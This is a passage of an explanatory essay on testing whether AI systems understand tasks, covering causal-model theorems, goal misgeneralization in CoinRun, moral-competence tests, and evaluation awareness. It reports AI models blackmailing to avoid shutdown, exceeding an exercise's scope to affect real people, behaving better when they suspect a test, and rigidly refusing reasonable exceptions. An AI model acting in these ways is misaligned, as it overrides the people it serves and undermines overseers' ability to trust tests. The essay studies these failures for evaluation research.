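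The theorem's main condition is low regret under every change to every variable and every random mixture of such changes. No set of test variants can cover all of these, so passing the tests doesn't establish that a model meets the condition. A harbor program could pass a thousand tests with altered air pressure and still treat the barometer needle as a cause, if no test moved the needle without changing the pressure. Richens and Everitt expect that robustness to fewer changes still requires some causal knowledge, though less complete.

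The theorem also assumes that a system is reliable under all changes, and it implies that such a system has a causal model. A tester can't make that assumption, because they have seen reliability only under some changes and want to infer it for the rest.

#### New goals in a familiar environment

A year later, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result about new goals. Their agent takes a series of actions, and its goals can require up to n steps in order. For every such goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. A tester who knows only what the agent would choose can then estimate P, the chance that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

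√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 50% and δ is 10%, goals of up to 11 steps determine P to within 24 percentage points, and goals of up to 101 steps determine it to within 7.5. An agent that can achieve long goals must therefore have learned accurate information about its environment. Richens and colleagues proved that agents that optimise only for their next step don't need this information.

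They add that the theorem shows the information is present in the agent's policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan. They also point out that coping with new environments takes more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Suppose two variables change at the same moment. An agent that knows how likely each combination of their values is after each action can pursue any goal, even if it doesn't know which variable affects the other. Once someone changes one of the variables from outside, the agent needs to know which affects which. So completing hundreds of different jobs in one company's software doesn't show that a model can cope when the software changes.

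#### One record, opposite choices

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, show that even a complete record of a system's behavior in familiar conditions may not settle what it will do next. Their example is a medical AI that knows exactly how well two treatments work for ordinary patients. Two causal models fit everything it knows, including how the results go along with blood pressure. But the models disagree about patients who also take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. These are the percentages of patients who do well, worked out from the example's equations:

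| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either causal model | 40 | 60 |
| Patients on the second drug, one causal model | 20 | 80 |
| Patients on the second drug, the other causal model | 80 | 40 |

For patients on the second drug, the AI will choose B if it has learned one model and A if it has learned the other. Nobody can tell from its record which it has learned. Bellot and colleagues also worked out when a tester can rule out at least one of the choices. The tester is more likely to be able to do so if many patients in the record already had the blood pressure that the second drug produces. Testers therefore learn more from cases close to the conditions they expect than from many cases far from them.

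### Predicting success from a task's demands

Some researchers try to forecast success without deciding whether a model understands anything. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) rate how demanding each question is on 18 scales, which run from 0 to "5 or more" and cover abilities such as logical reasoning, areas of knowledge, and how unusual the question is. An AI model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. The researchers then trained a separate forecasting program for each of 15 language models, using these ratings and the models' results.

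Each forecaster's score was, in effect, how often it gave a higher chance of success to a question the model got right than to one the model got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5, and so would a benchmark average, because it gives every question the same chance.

The forecasters averaged 0.84 on new questions from tasks they had trained on, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model to forecast directly from the text of the questions. It scored 0.84 on familiar tasks too, but fell to 0.79 on new tasks and much further on new benchmarks, so the ratings generalised better than what the language model had learned from the text. The forecasts based on ratings still got worse as conditions became less familiar, most of all for reasoning models such as o1. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to gaps in their data, including a shortage of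 very hard questions.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, which summarizes the later version published in *Nature*, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting whether models such as GPT-4o will succeed on new tasks. In the 2025 version, GPT-4o answered 71% of all the questions correctly, so a forecaster who always predicted success would have been right about 71% of the time without using any ratings.

The ratings also help to explain failures. According to Microsoft, the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" benchmark and below 15% on another because the second demands much more. Likewise, a model that fails in a new setting may have met a harder case of something it understands. The evidence for the method so far comes mostly from self-contained written questions. It is unclear whether the method would work as well for an agent that spends days on a job, where early mistakes affect later steps.

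### Driverless cars at a closed freeway

Driverless cars have a long record of actual use. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has found that its cars are in fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Suppose several of these cars still drove into a stretch of freeway closed for construction, and nobody was hurt.

This failure would not contradict the finding. An injury-crash rate over millions of miles mostly reflects the situations that the cars meet every day, and it counts only crashes that injure someone, so a car that drives into a closure without hurting anyone doesn't raise it. The rate is good evidence about the risk of injury on the kinds of road where the cars have driven most, but weak evidence about how they handle rare arrangements of cones, barriers and police.

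The incident would show that the company's preparation and testing had missed something, but it would not by itself show that the cars don't understand road closures. A car might enter a closed road because it failed to detect the barriers, because its map was out of date, or because it detected everything and didn't grasp that the road was shut. Engineers could separate these explanations by replaying the scene in a simulator with clearer barriers or a corrected map. If the car then stopped, the fault lay in its detection or its map. If it still drove in, they would have better evidence that it doesn't understand what a closure requires.

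### Recognizing unfamiliar conditions and stopping

A system doesn't have to cope with every new condition if it can detect the ones it can't handle and either stop or refer the task to a person. If it can accurately estimate its chance of error, and a mistake is ten times as bad as a referral, it should refer the task whenever that chance is above 10%.

Estimates of error tend to be least reliable in unfamiliar conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (2022) examined a model that summarized text. Researchers often use *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a piece of text is according to a model, as a sign of the model's confidence. The rank correlation between perplexity and people's ratings of the summaries was 0.256 on the kind of article the model had trained on, but only 0.068 on an unfamiliar kind of text. If there were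 no ties, choosing by perplexity would identify the better of two summaries about 63% of the time on familiar text and 53% on unfamiliar text, so it would be little better than chance for deciding which unfamiliar summaries to withhold.

Underspecification suggests another way to notice unfamiliar conditions: training several systems and seeing whether they agree. Systems A and B agree on every parcel at the old depot but disagree on half the parcels at the new one. If a person handles those parcels without error and the systems handle the rest, the depot makes no mistakes. D'Amour and colleagues note that groups of networks are effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs in this way. In their experiment, two copies of the image network disagreed on 16% of the standard pictures but on 51% of pictures showing objects in unusual settings. The method fails if all the systems have learned the same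 shortcut. Two systems that both looked for stickers would agree on every parcel at the new depot and be wrong about half of them.

Language models can also say that they can't answer a question. The models that Golsefid tested reliably flagged questions with missing information or invented evidence, but not those with impossible premises. So reliably declining one kind of unanswerable question doesn't mean a model will decline another, much as Boglioni and colleagues found for unfamiliar datasets. A test of this ability also needs answerable questions, since a model that declined everything would never give a wrong answer but would be useless.

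Stopping can be dangerous too. A car that halts in a freeway lane because it doesn't recognize what is ahead may cause a crash, and a medical model that declines to answer in an emergency may delay treatment. To choose a safe way to stop, a system has to take into account what the task is for.

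## Understanding a task and pursuing its purpose

A system can know what a task is for and still pursue something else. In *goal misgeneralization*, a system keeps a skill, such as getting past obstacles, in a new setting but uses it to pursue a goal other than the intended one. A goal here is whatever the system uses its skill to bring about, and researchers can attribute one from behavior alone, without assuming that the system wants anything.

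### A coin that moved

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play CoinRun, a simple video game. The character starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The program earned a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. The levels varied, so the program could not rely on a memorized route, but the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

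The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the character could reach. The program still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, going right had earned the same reward as going for the coin, and it was apparently easier to learn. The reward was correct. A faulty reward is a separate problem, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls goal misspecification.

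Counting only the coins collected could have hidden the failure. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a similar agent that got the moved coin in 59% of levels. But a character that runs to the right will touch many coins by accident, and a baseline agent got the coin in 55.5% of levels. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

"Go right" was also a guess about the program's goal, which might have been to reach the wall. Langosco and colleagues tested this by letting the character pass through the wall. The character reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right.

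Putting the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, much as a few misplaced stickers would have exposed system B at the parcel depot. But developers can do this only for coincidences they have noticed. In another experiment, a program learned to reach a yellow line in a maze, but nothing in its training indicated whether the color or the shape mattered. When it then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

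### Why more skill can make things worse

A system that skillfully pursues the wrong goal can do more harm than one that has lost its skill. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit colored spheres in a certain order. During training, a partner visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always used a wrong order. The agent kept following and was penalized repeatedly, even though it could observe its rewards. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map. An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually scores 0 or 1 in this game, while the agent that skillfully followed the wrong partner scored well below zero.

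*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains why understanding a task better may not make an agent pursue its purpose. Some agents plan by using a model to predict the results of their actions and then rating those results. If the ratings are wrong, a better model can leave the agent "planning more competently towards the wrong goal." For example, a scheduling assistant that has learned to fill people's calendars will fill them more thoroughly as it gets better at handling time zones. Tests that change the rules of a task mostly check the agent's predictions, so an agent with the wrong ratings could pass them all.

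Understanding a task, as defined here, includes grasping its purpose, so the CoinRun program only partly understood its task. Even a system that fully grasps the purpose may not pursue it, just as a burglar can understand a lock as well as a locksmith does and use that knowledge to steal. Understanding is therefore not enough to make a system safe.

It can be hard to tell whether a system has misunderstood a purpose or disregarded it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) concerns a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the exercise's intended scope and affected real people and organizations. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model was running without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its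 general releases.

The count of nine doesn't show whether the model misunderstood the scope of the exercise or recognized the limit and ignored it. A tester could ask the model, in a separate conversation, whether such actions are within scope. If it reliably said no, misunderstanding would be a less likely explanation.

### Safety without understanding

Some systems are safe without understanding anything. Suppose a sensor in a goods lift cuts the motor when the load exceeds 60 kilograms. It would stop the lift from carrying the 27-kilogram and 35-kilogram crates together. The sensor has no information about cables or injuries, but it weighs every load put in the lift, and an engineer can test it at every whole kilogram from 0 to 200.

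If the cable rusts until it can hold only 40 kilograms, the sensor will still allow a load of 50. An inspector who knows what the limit is for will look for rust and lower the limit. So the lift depends on the understanding of the people who built and maintain it.

This arrangement works because the lift has one job and a narrow range of inputs. Nobody can test an AI agent on every case that open-ended work might involve, or restrict it to the cases already tested. If the agent has to act well under a wide enough range of changes, Richens and Everitt's theorem implies that it needs a good deal of causal knowledge. It may need less if it can safely stop and ask. Whether safety requires understanding therefore depends on how wide a range of changes the system must handle and on who else is monitoring it.

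### The torn shirt and the extra cent

A tester can also use small edits to check whether a system responds to the purpose of a rule. Some edits change the purpose or a fact relevant to it, and others change only surface details.

DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, used a case that suits this method. A shop accepts returned shirts only in their original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that is not in its original condition, because it was torn when it arrived. Of the people who judged this case, 72.7% would accept the return, mostly because the customer was not to blame. Language models usually refused, on the ground that the policy required the original condition. Here are some possible variants:

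| Case | What changed | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|
| The shirt was torn when it arrived. Should the shop take it back? | Starting case | Yes |
| The customer tore the shirt on a fence. Should the shop take it back? | A relevant fact | No |
| A kettle was cracked when it arrived. Should the shop take it back? | Only the surface | Yes |
| The shirt was torn when it arrived. Should the shop put it back on sale? | The purpose of the decision | No |

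A model that always refuses gets the second and fourth cases right, and a model that always agrees gets the first and third right. A model that looks for the words "when it arrived" fails only the fourth.

A tester can also vary a relevant quantity, such as distance. When an address was 15 miles outside a shop's delivery area, 90.6% of people refused to deliver, but when it was 0.01 miles outside, 59.6% agreed to. The models' answers depended much less on the distance. When a friend asked for flour for a birthday cake and set a limit of $10, but the flour cost $10.01, 92.3% of people bought it.

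GPT-4o refused to buy the flour, which cost one cent more than the limit. When prompted to weigh consequences, it argued that going over the limit might upset the friend. When prompted to think about virtues, it argued that the extra cent would be a minor breach of integrity. Its reasons changed to fit the prompt while its verdict stayed the same, so the stated reasons probably did not determine the verdict.

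The majority isn't always right, and the participants were Americans with no special training in the jobs described. DiSorbo and colleagues also accept that rigid rule-following may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many people. Such a test should therefore include some cases where the right response is to follow the rule.

### Acceptable answers and the right reasons

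In 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and other researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* in *Nature*. The paper distinguishes *moral performance*, the ability to produce morally appropriate outputs, from *moral competence*, the ability to produce them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. UAB, a co-author's university, quotes the paper's claim that competence "is likely to be the best evidence for reliable moral performance at scale."

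The university gives the example of a model that decides how to allocate organ transplants. Haas and colleagues call for both "adversarial" and "confirmatory" tests. If the model ranks two patients acceptably, an adversarial test might try to break the result by changing the patients' names or the order in which the prompt describes them, which should not affect the ranking. A confirmatory test might make one patient's need much more urgent and check whether the ranking responds.

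Haas and colleagues also point out that moral decisions depend on many considerations, some of them not moral, and that people disagree about morality. Two countries might reasonably give different weight to a patient's age, so a tester can't always judge a model's ranking of patients against a single correct one. The tester can still check whether a model whose stated criteria exclude age gives the same ranking when only the ages change.

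Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that many existing tests highlight the morally relevant facts in advance. Such a test can show how a model weighs those facts but not whether it would have noticed them, the same ambiguity as in Ana's mistake about the heavier planet. The paper also objects to scoring only the verdict. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, argue for judging the quality and consistency of the reasoning instead.

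Scale AI's *MoReBench* scores the reasoning that models write about 1,000 morally ambiguous scenarios. These scores were largely uncorrelated with scores on mathematics and coding benchmarks, so a model's progress in those subjects is weak evidence of better moral reasoning. MoReBench assesses only what a model writes, and a model's stated reasons don't always match its behavior.

Moral competence is also only an ability, which a system can have without using. A model might rank patients for the right reasons when asked for its opinion, but do something else when it has a strong goal of its own.

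### Training on reasons and training on examples

If a model learns why a norm exists, it should do better on cases that its training didn't cover. Two sets of experiments compared training on reasons with training on examples alone.

DiSorbo and colleagues trained GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on people's answers to cases like the torn shirt. Some versions learned from yes-or-no answers alone, and others from answers with explanations. The researchers then compared how often the models and people refused to make an exception. If a model always refuses to buy the flour and 7.7% of people do, the gap is 92.3 percentage points. These are the average gaps:

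| Training | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| None of this kind | 42.6 | 37.4 |
| Yes-or-no answers | 29.3 | 16.2 |
| Answers with explanations | 15.9 | 21.9 |
| Answers with explanations, tested on other scenarios | 23.6 | 15.8 |

GPT-4o learned more from 50 explanations than from 303 yes-or-no answers, although the two figures cover slightly different sets of scenarios. Gemini, which had 303 examples of each kind, did slightly better with the yes-or-no answers. *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets* (2025), which covers ordinary tasks rather than norms, also found mixed effects. Training on explanations helped considerably with some difficult tasks but helped less, or distracted the models, on simpler ones.

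The bottom row shows that what the models learned from explanations carried over to different scenarios. For example, a model trained on the flour scenario also made decisions about returns and deliveries that were closer to people's. DiSorbo and colleagues ruled out that the models had merely become less likely to refuse in general. But their figures for new scenarios cover only models trained on explanations, so we can't tell how models trained on bare answers would have compared.

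*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied more serious misconduct. In fictional dilemmas, some earlier models had blackmailed an engineer to prevent a shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 did something harmful in 22% of runs, averaged over dilemmas about blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training it on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%.

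Those dilemmas closely resembled the training examples. For comparison, the researchers used less similar conversations, in which a user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant is never the one tempted. A small set of these conversations reduced misconduct in the three dilemmas as much as a set 28 times as large whose examples resembled the test. The model also did better on a broader assessment of its behavior.

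The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. As a last step, Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, the document in which Anthropic sets out how Claude should behave. The rate of misconduct was 19% without that step and about 1% with it.

Training on scenarios similar to the test generalized less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations very different from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, the first model released after Anthropic adopted the newer methods.

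These results support teaching reasons but don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The instruction that produced the better examples also called for openness and for leaving final decisions to people, and the rewriting could have improved the advice in several ways at once. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 are also different models. Kutasov and colleagues add that they can't rule out harmful behavior in situations their tests don't cover.

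### When a model suspects a test

Compared with tests of what a model can do, tests of what it pursues are easier to pass without having the quality being measured. A model that recognizes a test of base 9 addition still has to add in base 9 to pass. But if a model can work out what the testers hope to see in a test of what it pursues, it can behave that way during the test, whatever it would do otherwise. A model that understands its situation better will also be better at working this out.

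Models now very often suspect that they are being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release Claude model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), names the model as Claude Mythos 5.2.

Suppose a model behaves well in all 500 test cases. If the cases represented ordinary use, this would rule out a failure rate above 0.6% with 95% confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 96% of them, only 20 cases show how it behaves when it doesn't, and 20 good results rule out only a failure rate above 14%. The model may have suspected a test in some of those 20 as well, since it can recognize a test without writing that it has.

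Good behavior is weak evidence of a good goal if models with bad goals would usually behave well too, just as failure is weak evidence about ability if capable models would usually fail. Suppose half of all models have the intended goal, and a test is passed by all of them and by 40% of the other models. A model that passes then has a 71% chance of having the intended goal. If the other models all recognize the test and behave well during it, every model passes and the chance stays at 50%.

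The 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently because of its suspicion. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and judged that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema points out that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the behavior changed. A model that suspects a test might be more careful because someone is watching, or less careful because it thinks nobody can get hurt.

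In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat, with and without an opening line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line lowered the model's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the rate barely moved, from 57% to 53%. Peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used only one task. The model may also have learned from the line that the purpose of the task included how it reached the result. In that case, some of the drop would come from understanding the task better and not from behaving well because it was being tested.

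The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. Models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in follow-ups to AISI's cybersecurity exercise. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the tests.

Models' awareness of being tested has grown quickly. Hobbhahn, in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that Claude Sonnet 3.7 mentioned being in a test in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases, and gives 20.6% for a later model. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within months. These figures come from different tests, so they don't form a single trend.

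Testers have responded by making their tests more realistic and by measuring whether models recognize a test as well as how they behave in it. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed four models in a simulated AI company as research assistants and looked for sabotage of safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. Interpreting that result requires knowing whether the models could tell such simulations from real use, which the researchers also tested.

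A tester can also check for what cheema calls *evaluation invariance*, which means the model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is being tested. Peralice's added line is a simple version of this check, and Fable 5.2 failed it. A pass would be harder to interpret, since a model that nearly always suspects a test may behave the same with and without the line only because it suspected a test both times.
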